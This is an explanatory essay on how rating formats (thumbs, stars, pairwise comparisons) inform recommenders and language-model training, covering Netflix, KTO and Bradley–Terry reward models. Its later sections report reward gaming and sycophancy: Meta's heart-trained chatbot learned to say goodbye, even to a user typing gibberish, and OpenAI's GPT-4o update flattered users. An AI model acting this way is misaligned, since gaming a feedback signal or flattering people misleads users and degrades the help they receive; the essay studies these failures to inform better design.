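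These numbers deserve some caution because Cosley and colleagues were studying whether a recommender's interface sways people's opinions of the films. Any influence that pushed both ratings the same way would inflate the agreement between them, perhaps by different amounts on the three scales. The figures are also lower bounds, so they don't strictly prove that the six-point scale carries more information than the two-point one. The gap between the bound and the true amount could differ from scale to scale, although it would have to differ a lot to reverse a factor of two.

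Kluver and colleagues also measured the information in a recommender's predictions and found that predictions based on coarse ratings were less useful to users.

### What a second of rating buys

People take longer to rate on a finer scale, so they may give fewer ratings. Kluver and colleagues therefore divided the bits in a rating by the seconds it takes. They estimated 0.108 bits per second for the 2-point scale and 0.188, about 74% more, for the 10-point scale.

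The timings came from a second study, Sparling and Sen's *Rating* (2011), in which 348 people rated films and product reviews online with a like button, thumbs, five stars or a 100-point slider. Films took 3.91 seconds each with thumbs, 4.09 with stars and 5.13 with the slider. Dividing 0.423 bits by 3.91 seconds gives the 0.108 bits per second for thumbs. Sparling and Sen didn't time a ten-point scale, but the figure of 0.188 bits per second implies about 4.3 seconds, between their times for stars and the slider.

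Thumbs do worse on this measure because they save only about 0.4 seconds per film on these figures. Sparling and Sen suggest that people rate in two stages, first recalling or experiencing the item and then choosing a rating. On their account, the scale makes more difference to the time for films, which people recall quickly, than for product reviews, which they had to read. Using the slider instead of thumbs added 31% to the time for a film but only 10% to the time for a review. For an annotator who spends several minutes reading a chatbot's answer, a finer scale would add an even smaller percentage.

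Sparling and Sen also tried to measure mental effort by asking people, while they rated, to click a button as soon as it turned red. People using the like button reacted faster than those using the other formats, but the differences among thumbs, stars and slider were too small to be conclusive. The study therefore gives little evidence that stars take much more effort than thumbs, at least for people who have agreed to take a survey.

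The absolute rates are rough. Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on a page by the number of items on it, including those that people skipped, so a completed rating took longer than reported. They also awarded points for speed. Both choices would affect thumbs and stars alike, so the comparison between them should be more reliable than the absolute rates.

A more serious weakness is that the bits and the seconds came from different people in different studies. Kluver and colleagues described an experiment that would fix this by randomly assigning users to rating scales, having them rate the same films twice, some time apart, and comparing the results. In 2012 they reported that nobody had run it, and it seems nobody has since. In October 2026, Hu, Ahn and Jasin wrote in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* that they still knew of no public randomised experiment that varied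 both the length and the scale of a feedback questionnaire.

### Why thumbs barely separate bad from terrible

Mutual information averages over all the films in a dataset, so it doesn't show that a thumb can be informative about one film and nearly uninformative about another. Fisher information does, because it measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate a single item's value.

Hu and colleagues apply it to companies that choose which products to send to a group of subscribers. An item's value $w$ is how much customers like it on average. One customer's liking is $w$ plus a personal deviation, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scale has thresholds $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$, and the customer gives rating $s$ when their liking falls between $\theta_{s-1}$ and $\theta_s$. This is the ordered-probit model, a bell-curve relative of the logistic formula for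 thumbs. Let $a_s = \theta_s - w$ be how far threshold $s$ lies above the item's value. The chance of rating $s$ is then $p_s = \Phi(a_s) - \Phi(a_{s-1})$, and the information in one rating is

$$I(w) = \sum_{s} \frac{\left[\phi(a_s)-\phi(a_{s-1})\right]^2}{p_s}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The lowest threshold is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. Each denominator is the probability of one rating, and each numerator is the square of how fast that probability changes as $w$ changes. An answer is informative when a small change in value would noticeably change what people answer. If customers could report their exact liking, the information would be 1. After $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimated value is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(w)}$.

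With thumbs there is one threshold. If the item lies a distance $d$ from it, the formula reduces to

$$I = \frac{\phi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,[1-\Phi(d)]}$$

At the threshold, $\phi(0)^2$ is $1/(2\pi)$ and the denominator is 1/4, so the information is $2/\pi$, or 0.64. A single thumb there gives nearly two thirds as much information as an exact report. The information falls to about 0.13 two standard deviations away and to about 0.015 three away.

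The following table applies the formula to items below the threshold. It compares thumbs with a five-point scale whose thresholds lie 0.2 and 1 on either side of the thumbs threshold, as in Hu and colleagues' simulations. The last two columns give the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

| Distance below threshold | Thumbs up | Information, thumb | Information, five-point | Thumbs needed | Five-point ratings needed |
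|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 157 | 110 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 228 | 126 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13 | 0.46 | 763 | 216 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.015 | 0.13 | about 6,900 | 753 |

Suppose a bad film lies three standard deviations below the threshold and a terrible one lies four below. A hundred people rate each. The bad film has an 87% chance of getting no thumbs up at all, and the terrible one has a 99.7% chance. In most cases the learner receives a hundred thumbs down for each film. It would need thousands of ratings to tell them apart.

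A chatbot's developer also has trouble using thumbs ratings to tell useless answers from dangerous ones if nearly everyone gives both a thumbs down. A five-point scale helps because it separates degrees of rejection, so people can rate a dangerous answer below a useless one.

Thumbs are just as weak at the top, since the formula is symmetric: they separate good from excellent as poorly as bad from terrible.

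### Measuring information where the decision is

How much information a format gives depends on the item, so a designer comparing formats has to decide which items to measure it on. Hu and colleagues show that averaging over all items can be badly misleading when the learner has to choose.

Take a company that picks five recipes out of forty. Better estimates of the best and worst recipes won't change the menu, while better estimates of those near fifth place might. Write $\zeta_i$ for the cutoff that item $i$ has to beat and $\psi_i$ for how likely its value is to lie right at that cutoff (the probability density there). Hu and colleagues prove that with many answers, $n$ for each item, the expected value lost by picking the wrong items approaches

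$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{\psi_i}{I(\zeta_i)}\right]$$

In simulations with 1 to 100 answers per item, an approximation that uses only the information at the cutoff came within about 7% of the true loss. Averaging the information over all the values an item might have could misstate the loss by more than half.

They then estimated the information in real ratings, using 200 films from MovieLens, a film recommender run for research. They assumed that a platform wants to find the ten best films and that four or five stars counts as a like. At the top-ten cutoff, a five-point rating carries information of 0.78 and a like/dislike answer 0.45, a ratio of 1.73. The like/dislike answer carries less because the films competing for tenth place are good, so most viewers like them. A value of 0.45 corresponds to a film about one standard deviation above the threshold for a like, which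 roughly five viewers in six would give a thumbs up.

The ratio depends on how far the cutoff for picking films lies above the like/dislike threshold. It is 1.83 if the platform picks only the top 5 films and 1.63 if it picks 20, because picking more films lowers the cutoff. In simulations, the ratio ranged from about 1.5, when the cutoff was near the threshold, to 3.2, when the cutoff was far above it. These figures assume that people use thumbs and stars equally consistently. If they use thumbs more consistently, the advantage of stars is smaller.

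### Netflix's change from stars to thumbs

The figures so far describe only the answers people gave, but Netflix found that the format also changes how many people answer. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the company tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and got three times as many ratings as with stars. Netflix dropped the five-star scale for everyone in April 2017.

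Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributes people's avoidance of star ratings to confusion about what the stars were for, rather than to the extra work of using a finer scale. On shopping and review sites, a customer's stars go into a public average. Netflix used them to personalise suggestions, and the stars it displayed next to a film were a prediction for that one viewer. They had never been an average of users' ratings, as Wattles (2017) reported in *Netflix Ditches Star Rating System For 'Thumbs Up, Thumbs Down'*. People who saw thumbs understood that they were training the system on their own taste.

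The test therefore changed at least two things, the number of options and what people thought they were doing. A five-point scale with a clearer label might have produced part of the increase. The 200% figure also measures growth in ratings rather than in people rating, so some of it could have come from subscribers who already rated films and now rated more of them.

Two levels of feedback suited Netflix partly because it stopped showing a title on a person's homepage after a thumbs down. Bad and terrible films got the same treatment, so Netflix had little need to tell them apart. Differences among films that people like matter more, because the recommender has to choose which of many similar films to show first.

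Netflix later added detail at that end. In April 2022 (The Washington Times, 2022), it introduced a double thumbs up, reasoning that viewers' feelings can go beyond like or dislike. According to Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, a single thumbs up leads to similar suggestions, while a double one makes them more specific, for instance by favouring other shows with the same cast.

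By the Fisher formula, a new level makes estimates more precise near its own threshold and does almost nothing elsewhere. Suppose viewers give two thumbs when their liking is at least two standard deviations above the ordinary threshold. The information in one answer then rises from 0.13 to 0.70 for a film whose value lies at the upper threshold, but stays at 0.13 for a film two standard deviations below the ordinary threshold.

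In 2018 Netflix removed written reviews, which Reisinger (2018) reported that the vast majority of users didn't use, and kept the thumbs. Its newest control is binary again. *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026) describes a recommendation tab, at first for a small group of subscribers, where each title has a button for keeping it in the line-up or asking Netflix not to recommend it again. Subscribers are judging the recommendation itself, so their answer corresponds directly to the action Netflix will take.

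### Counting the people who don't answer

Hu and colleagues combine the information in an answer with the chance of getting one. Their measure is the expected information per person asked:

$$\text{information per person} = Q \times \alpha \times \beta$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, $\alpha$ is the share of people who complete the questionnaire, and $\beta$ is the information in one answer, measured relative to a like/dislike answer. $\beta$ is therefore 1 for thumbs, and it is 1.73 for the five-point scale on MovieLens.

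With the same number of questions, stars are better than thumbs only if their completion rate is more than 1/1.73, or 58%, of the rate for thumbs.

Netflix's result implies a much larger drop. If 1,000 people see a prompt and 300 respond with a thumb, the total information is 300 × 0.45 = 135. If only 100 respond with stars, the total is 100 × 0.78 = 78. It would take about 173 star ratings to provide as much information as the 300 thumbs.

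Hu and colleagues also consider a milder case, in which a five-point question is 25% more burdensome than a like/dislike question and people abandon a questionnaire in proportion to its total burden. Stars then supply 1.38 times as much information as thumbs when each format has its best length. The missing randomised experiment matters because the completion rates in both cases are assumptions, and whether stars or thumbs are better changes within the range of plausible values.

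The break-even point also depends on the decision. If a five-point answer is worth only 1.5 thumbs, stars lose their advantage once completion falls by a third. If it is worth 3.2, they keep their advantage until completion falls by 69%, so they would still be slightly more informative even with Netflix's drop. For items three standard deviations from the threshold, the five-point rating in the table above is worth about nine thumbs, so 100 star ratings would be three times as informative as 300 thumbs. Given the same drop in completion, a company that wants to find its most popular films could reasonably choose thumbs, while someone looking for the worst failures should choose a finer scale.

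Netflix's headline figure counts ratings without measuring how much information they carry. Hu and colleagues simulated a choice among five questionnaires under several completion patterns. Choosing the questionnaire with the most responses gave a loss 14% to 28% higher than the best questionnaire's, while choosing the one with the most information per person gave a loss within about 2% of the best on average.

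People who answer may also differ from people who don't. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, customers with strong opinions were more likely to respond, and the platform ignored this. The loss rose in one arrangement of the items and fell in another. A change of format could alter who responds as well as how many, and the 200% figure doesn't measure who responds.

Choosing which items to ask about also helps. In simulations with like/dislike answers, using a first round of answers to choose the items for a second round cut the loss by 38% to 54% compared with collecting the same number of answers in one round.

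### Why the two measures disagree

Kluver and colleagues' bits per second favour the finer scale, while Hu and colleagues' information per person favours thumbs when stars cut completion to a third. Both can be right about the same situation. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 would give a thumb and only 100 would use a ten-point scale:

| | Thumbs | Ten points |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer, out of 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
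| Bits per answer | 0.423 | 0.813 |
| Total bits | 127 | 81 |
| Total time spent answering | 1,173 s | 433 s |
| Bits per second | 0.108 | 0.188 |
| Bits per person asked | 0.127 | 0.081 |

The 900 people who ignore the ten-point scale spend no time on it, so they lower its bits per person but not its bits per second.

Bits per second is the better measure when the developer uses paid annotators, because they answer every question and the expense is their time. Information per person is better when the developer has a limited number of users, each of whom can ignore the request. Response rates measured on volunteers or paid annotators are a poor guide to how often customers will respond. In Sparling and Sen's survey, volunteers rated 73.9% of items with thumbs and 69.5% with stars, a relative drop of 6%. In Netflix's test, the drop was 67%.

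The measures also differ in whose value they concern. Kluver and colleagues define value as what a film is worth to the person rating it, while Hu and colleagues define it as the average over all customers and count differences in taste as noise. Someone who dislikes every horror film and consistently gives them one star is a reliable source about their own taste, but is only one noisy data point about how much the public likes horror. A recommender that serves individuals needs to know each person's taste, while a company that sends everyone the same box, or a developer who trains one chatbot for all its users, needs to know the average.

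## Collecting binary approval

People who use an app's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rate different items and apply different standards. One user approves of anything that works, while another approves only when impressed. A learner that treats every rating alike can overrate an item because the people who rated it were easy to please.

To allow for this, suppose that person $u$ approves item $i$ when its value $v_i$ plus some noise $\varepsilon$ exceeds the person's own threshold $\tau_u$. If the noise is logistic,

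$$P(\text{up}) = P(v_i + \varepsilon > \tau_u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - \tau_u)}}$$

This is the earlier formula for thumbs, except that each person now has a separate threshold.

### Strict and lenient raters

The formula depends only on the difference between value and threshold, so a strict rater judging good answers can approve as often as a lenient rater judging poor ones. A rater with a threshold of 2 who sees answers worth 3 approves 73% of them, as does a rater with a threshold of −1 who sees answers worth 0. If the two never judge the same answers, a learner can't separate the quality of the answers from the strictness of the raters, however many ratings it collects.

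Having both raters judge some of the same answers resolves the ambiguity. Suppose they both judge a batch of answers worth 1 each, and the strict rater approves 27% while the lenient one approves 88%. In log-odds these figures are −1 and 2, so the raters' thresholds are 3 apart, and the strict rater's first batch must have been worth 3 more per answer than the lenient rater's. Two raters with no items in common can still be compared if a chain of shared items connects them through other raters.

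Many people rate the same popular films, but chatbot users almost never rate the same answers, because each of them judges answers to their own questions. Suppose people who chat for company approve freely and programmers rarely approve. It does no harm if the learner attributes this difference to the questions, but if it attributes the difference to something in the answers, such as a warm tone, training will add warmth everywhere.

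### How many people it takes to rank items

Differences in strictness also help a learner rank items, because if everyone had the same threshold and made no errors, thumbs would only sort items into two groups. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) worked out how much varied thresholds add. In their model, each of $n$ items has a score between 0 and 1, and each person approves exactly the items above their own threshold, which the platform doesn't know. Everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, so any difficulty in recovering that order comes from the binary format.

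The first person's answers split the items into two groups, and each later person's answers can split one of the existing groups in two. Only someone whose approval threshold lies between two items can put them in order, because anyone stricter rejects both and anyone more lenient approves both.

Ranking even two items perfectly this way takes infinitely many people on average. If thresholds are spread evenly and the two scores differ by $g$, the platform needs an average of $1/g$ people to find one whose threshold falls in the gap, which is 10 people for a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 for a gap of 0.001. Tiny gaps are rare, but they occur often enough to make the average of $1/g$ infinite.

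Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask how close to perfect a ranking can get. They take the two most different rankings that fit all the thumbs and add up how many places each item moves between them. When there are many more people ($m$) than items, the expected total is about

$$\frac{2n^2}{m}\,D, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f_X$ and $f_Y$ are the densities of items and thresholds at each score, and $Y$ is a random person's threshold. $D$ is 1 when items and thresholds have the same distribution and larger otherwise.

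For 100 items and $D = 1$, a ranking based on approvals from a thousand people is off by a total of about 20 places. With ten thousand people, the total falls to about 2, which is what a single undecided pair of neighbours contributes. The number of people needed for a near-perfect ranking therefore grows with the square of the number of items. With error-free comparisons, a standard sorting algorithm can rank 100 items perfectly in fewer than 600 questions, and anyone can answer any of them.

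The gap is so large because most people's thresholds fall in places where the order is already settled, and the platform can't identify those people without asking them something. Villemaud and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that locates each new person's threshold by binary search. The person rates one item from the middle group, then one from the middle of the remaining groups, and so on, and finally rates everything in the group where the threshold lies. This takes roughly $\log n$ ratings per person, so a near-perfect ranking of 100 items would still need tens of thousands of ratings.

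A rough ranking requires much less feedback than an exact one. With as many people voting as there are items, each item's position is uncertain by only a place or two on average. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes are therefore a reasonable way to sort items into tiers, but not to order the items within a tier.

A scale with $k$ levels gives each person $k-1$ thresholds. If the thresholds are scattered independently, one person rating with five stars can replace four people giving a thumbs up or down, so 100 items need about 2,500 people instead of 10,000. The number of people needed still grows with the square of the number of items.

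It also helps to ask a question that puts people's approval thresholds in the range where the items score. If all the items score in the top half of the range but thresholds are spread across all of it, half the people approve everything, so $D$ is 2 and the platform needs twice as many people. Asking "Is this better than average?" instead of "Is this good?" raises the thresholds.

Villemaud and colleagues expect noise and real disagreement to make ranking from thumbs even harder. Both would also increase the number of comparisons needed, so the ratio of thumbs to comparisons could be quite different in practice.

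In this model, even unlimited thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings reveal only the order of the items, because stretching the scale leaves every rating unchanged as long as scores and thresholds move together. An item's approval rate is the share of people whose thresholds lie below its score, which can differ greatly from its value. In the painkiller example, the clean answer might get 90% approval and the misspelled one 60% if many people insist on correct spelling.

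### Training a language model on separate thumbs

To change how a chatbot writes, its developer needs a training method that accepts thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on unrelated answers. The developer can train a reward model to predict these ratings and then proceed as in ordinary RLHF. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that skips the reward model. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

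Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability before training. KTO uses the log-ratio of the two, and the average of that log-ratio over the answers the model now tends to give:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

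With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, each labelled answer then counts for

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if approved} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if disapproved} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match the label.

With the default $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights set to 1, an approved answer has a loss of 0.5 before training, when $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both 0. If training raises the answer's log-ratio $r_\theta$ to 10 and leaves $z_0$ at 0, the loss falls to 0.27. If an indiscriminate change raises both to 10, the loss stays at 0.5. To lower the loss, the model therefore has to learn what distinguishes approved answers.

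The reference point $z_0$ in KTO works like an approval threshold, but it doesn't depend on the rater. KTO therefore doesn't correct for some raters being stricter than others.

KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a form of logistic regression that gives less weight to examples the model is confident about. Ordinary logistic regression gives the most weight to labels the model considers very unlikely. In KTO, a disapproved answer with $\beta(r_\theta - z_0) = 5$ gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled data but may also keep it from learning from examples that are difficult but necessary. A correct thumbs down on a dangerous answer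 that the model has become much more likely to give would be one such example.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer decide how much approved and disapproved answers count. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approved answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disapproved ones, but weighting disapproved answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The developer adds some cardinal information by choosing these weights, but every thumbs down still gets the same weight, whether the answer was useless or dangerous.

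### What training loses without pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains the language model without a separate reward model but needs pairs of answers. For KTO, they split each pair in existing comparison datasets into an approved and a disapproved answer. Used alone, KTO clearly beat DPO on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, while on Pythia models they found no significant difference. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, against 40.0% with DPO. KTO still scored 50.0% when they kept only one answer from each pair, which halved the data.

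*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a later paper from researchers at Meta, did the same for reward models. They took Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred answer in new pairs about 3% less accurately than a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as the training data grew and was marginal above 100,000 samples.

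Both results suggest that a learner loses little when it no longer sees answers to the same question together. They are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the labels in both experiments came from comparisons. An answer was labeled bad if it was worse than the one it was paired with, so strict and lenient annotators rejected the same share of answers. The data therefore lacked the differences in strictness that confuse a learner in practice.

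### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

The Meta researchers then used real reactions from users of the company's assistant, who can press and hold a message to add a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a response would get one. At the usual rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

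The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

The researchers next trained two chatbots with this reward added to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared both with a baseline in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each version:

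| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The two chatbots trained to earn hearts therefore learned to say goodbye, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one trained with more weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

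Even the 28% increase only raised hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts were already most common. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* proposes rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye earns no reward unless the user is leaving.

### The GPT-4o rollback

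OpenAI had a more public failure with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

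Besides the new reward signal from users' thumbs, the update included work on memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It partly blames the thumbs, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but doesn't measure how much they contributed. The episode is therefore better evidence that thumbs can be risky in a mixture of rewards than that they caused the sycophancy.

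OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal it had used in training. The trials also include side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, but these didn't expose the problem clearly enough to prevent the release.

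OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### When better help gets lower ratings

People can also rate an assistant lower when it helps them do better work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of them used a version that made them specify their goal and audience, then break the task into parts, before it produced a draft. The rest used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

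The more demanding assistant improved the briefs by 0.29 standard deviations. The advantage was still 0.21 on the second brief, when nobody had the extra steps. A language model scored the briefs, but human ratings of 107 of them showed a larger improvement than the model's scores did. Yet people rated the demanding assistant about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, and they felt less in control.

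These ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. The extra steps raised the average time for the first brief from 16 minutes to 28, and someone who wanted an adequate brief quickly may have been right to mark the assistant down. But people gave their ratings right after the first task, when they had felt all the effort, had no other brief to compare theirs with, and couldn't yet know that they would write a better second one.

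Agreeableness affects ratings too. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same language model four sets of instructions. The version told to put accuracy first kept to correct answers under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. In studies with about 200 people each, participants either discussed policy questions with one version or used it to improve their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality.

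Extra flattery didn't raise ratings above the ordinary model's, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. A developer who chose between these versions by satisfaction ratings would reject the accurate one but have no clear reason to prefer the most flattering version to the ordinary one.

Developers may learn little about longer-term benefits from likes. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, people who liked more of the assistant's suggestions also rated the experience more highly. But their likes were not significantly related to their well-being or to how much they felt in charge of the writing.

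### What more levels would have changed

Suppose people rate an answer by how good it feels, which is its value plus a bonus for flattery. An honest critique of someone's essay is worth 5 and gets no bonus. Empty praise is worth 3 and gets a bonus of 4, so it feels like a 7. If the person approves only answers that feel like a 6 or better, the praise gets a thumbs up and the critique gets a thumbs down. A star rating or an exact report of the person's feelings would also favour the praise. A finer scale measures those feelings more precisely, so it could make a model learn to flatter faster.

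Meta's chatbot favoured goodbyes mostly because users chose when to react, and they often did so as they were leaving. Voluntary five-star ratings given at the same moment would also have favoured goodbyes. Asking a random sample of users at random points in their conversations would reduce this self-selection without requiring a finer rating scale, although people could still ignore the question.

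When feedback is collected too early, a later measurement can help. The Meta researchers found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people may return to an assistant because it flatters them. The researchers also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual responses.

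Coarseness played a part in Meta's case. A heart has no negative counterpart, so answers that users disliked, found acceptable or never thought of rating all had the same label in the training data. A thumbs-down button would identify some of the disliked answers, and a rating scale would also show how much users disliked them.

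## Collecting comparisons and rankings

Comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters. Suppose person $u$ judges every item against a personal threshold $\tau_u$, as in the model for thumbs. When they choose between A and B, the threshold drops out:

$$(r_A - \tau_u) - (r_B - \tau_u) = r_A - r_B$$

The two raters who approved 27% and 88% of the same answers would therefore pick the better answer of a pair equally often, and a developer can pool their choices without correcting for strictness.

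The same subtraction prevents comparisons from showing whether either answer is acceptable. If one answer recommends 20 tablets of a painkiller and the other recommends 40, a preference for the first is recorded the same way as a preference between two good answers. A "both are bad" button would capture the difference, but raters would then be giving approval judgments as well as comparisons.

Forcing annotators to choose also hides indifference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate how much indifference can be hidden if people with no preference pick at random. When A wins 60% of the choices, as many as 80% of annotators may have had no preference, with the other 20% all preferring A. Letting people abstain reveals that share directly, though an abstention could still mean that both answers are excellent or that both are dangerous.

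### Fitting scores to choices

Suppose annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, in pairs, with 100 comparisons per pair. A beats B 60 times, A beats C 70 times and B beats C 80 times. The learner starts with a score of 0 for every answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 50 wins for each answer in each pair, or 100 wins per answer in total. The actual totals are 130 for A, 120 for B and 50 for C.

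The learner then moves each score in proportion to the difference between actual and predicted wins, which lowers the total penalty. With a step of 0.01 per win, the scores become 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and the predicted totals become 121.5, 114.3 and 64.2. A and B still have more wins than predicted and C has fewer, so the next step moves the scores further in the same directions. They settle at 0.44, 0.29 and −0.73:

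| Pair | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 53.6 |
| A over C | 70 | 76.4 |
| B over C | 80 | 73.6 |

None of the three predictions is right, because no set of scores could fit all three results. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 86% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. The fitted scores do give the right total for each answer, 130 for A, 120 for B and 50 for C. These matching totals matter later, when the annotators disagree.

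Real datasets rarely have 100 comparisons of the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that also uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

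A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. In the simplest version, the learner describes each answer by a list of features, such as its length and number of errors, and gives each feature a weight. It fits the weights by logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Reward models for chatbots use a neural network instead. With either method, a comparison between two answers also changes the scores of similar answers, including ones nobody has judged.

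### Which pairs to compare

The two answers in a pair usually come from the same language model, so they are often very similar, which limits what a learner can infer from the annotator's choice.

A comparison is most informative when the two answers differ clearly but annotators still sometimes disagree about which is better. Suppose each factual error lowers an answer's value by 0.2, and the learner is trying to estimate that figure. If two answers differ by $k$ errors and the better one wins with probability $P$, the Fisher information in one comparison is $k^2P(1-P)$. For a difference of one error, it is 0.25. For 12 errors it is 11, or 44 times as much, even though annotators pick the better answer 92% of the time. For 50 errors it falls to 0.11, because the result is almost certain in advance.

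Sun and colleagues tested the effect of pair choice in an experiment with more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (three open models, each with and without extra training) and Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models served as annotators, with simulated errors that were more common when two answers were close in value. The researchers used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a question, then checked how highly the annotating model scored that pick.

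In one experiment, researchers scored ten answers to each question and varied the score gap by pairing either the middle two or the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the answers at all. Random pairing, the usual way of collecting comparisons, produced gaps about as small, so it probably has the same weakness.

When the researchers paired answers at random, comparing answers to different questions produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same question. The benefit was largest where the answers to each question were alike. Comparing across questions made little difference when the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. The final test only compared answers to the same question, so the benefit can't have come from learning which questions tend to get better answers. It more likely came from the pairs being more varied.

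It isn't clear that people could compare answers to different questions. A reward model can easily compare a poem with a tax explanation because it scores every answer on one scale, but a human annotator may have no settled view on which is better. A developer could get more varied pairs of answers to a single question by using two different language models or different instructions, without asking annotators to do anything unusual.

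Sun and colleagues also compared the Bradley–Terry fit with simple classifiers that look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won. The classifiers did better overall, and their lead held as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley–Terry was better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators often disagree more than that, so Bradley–Terry may be a less natural default than its popularity would suggest. But the experiment tested the methods by having them pick the best of 500 answers, which depends only on how they rank the answers. It doesn't show which method better estimates the size of the gaps between answers.

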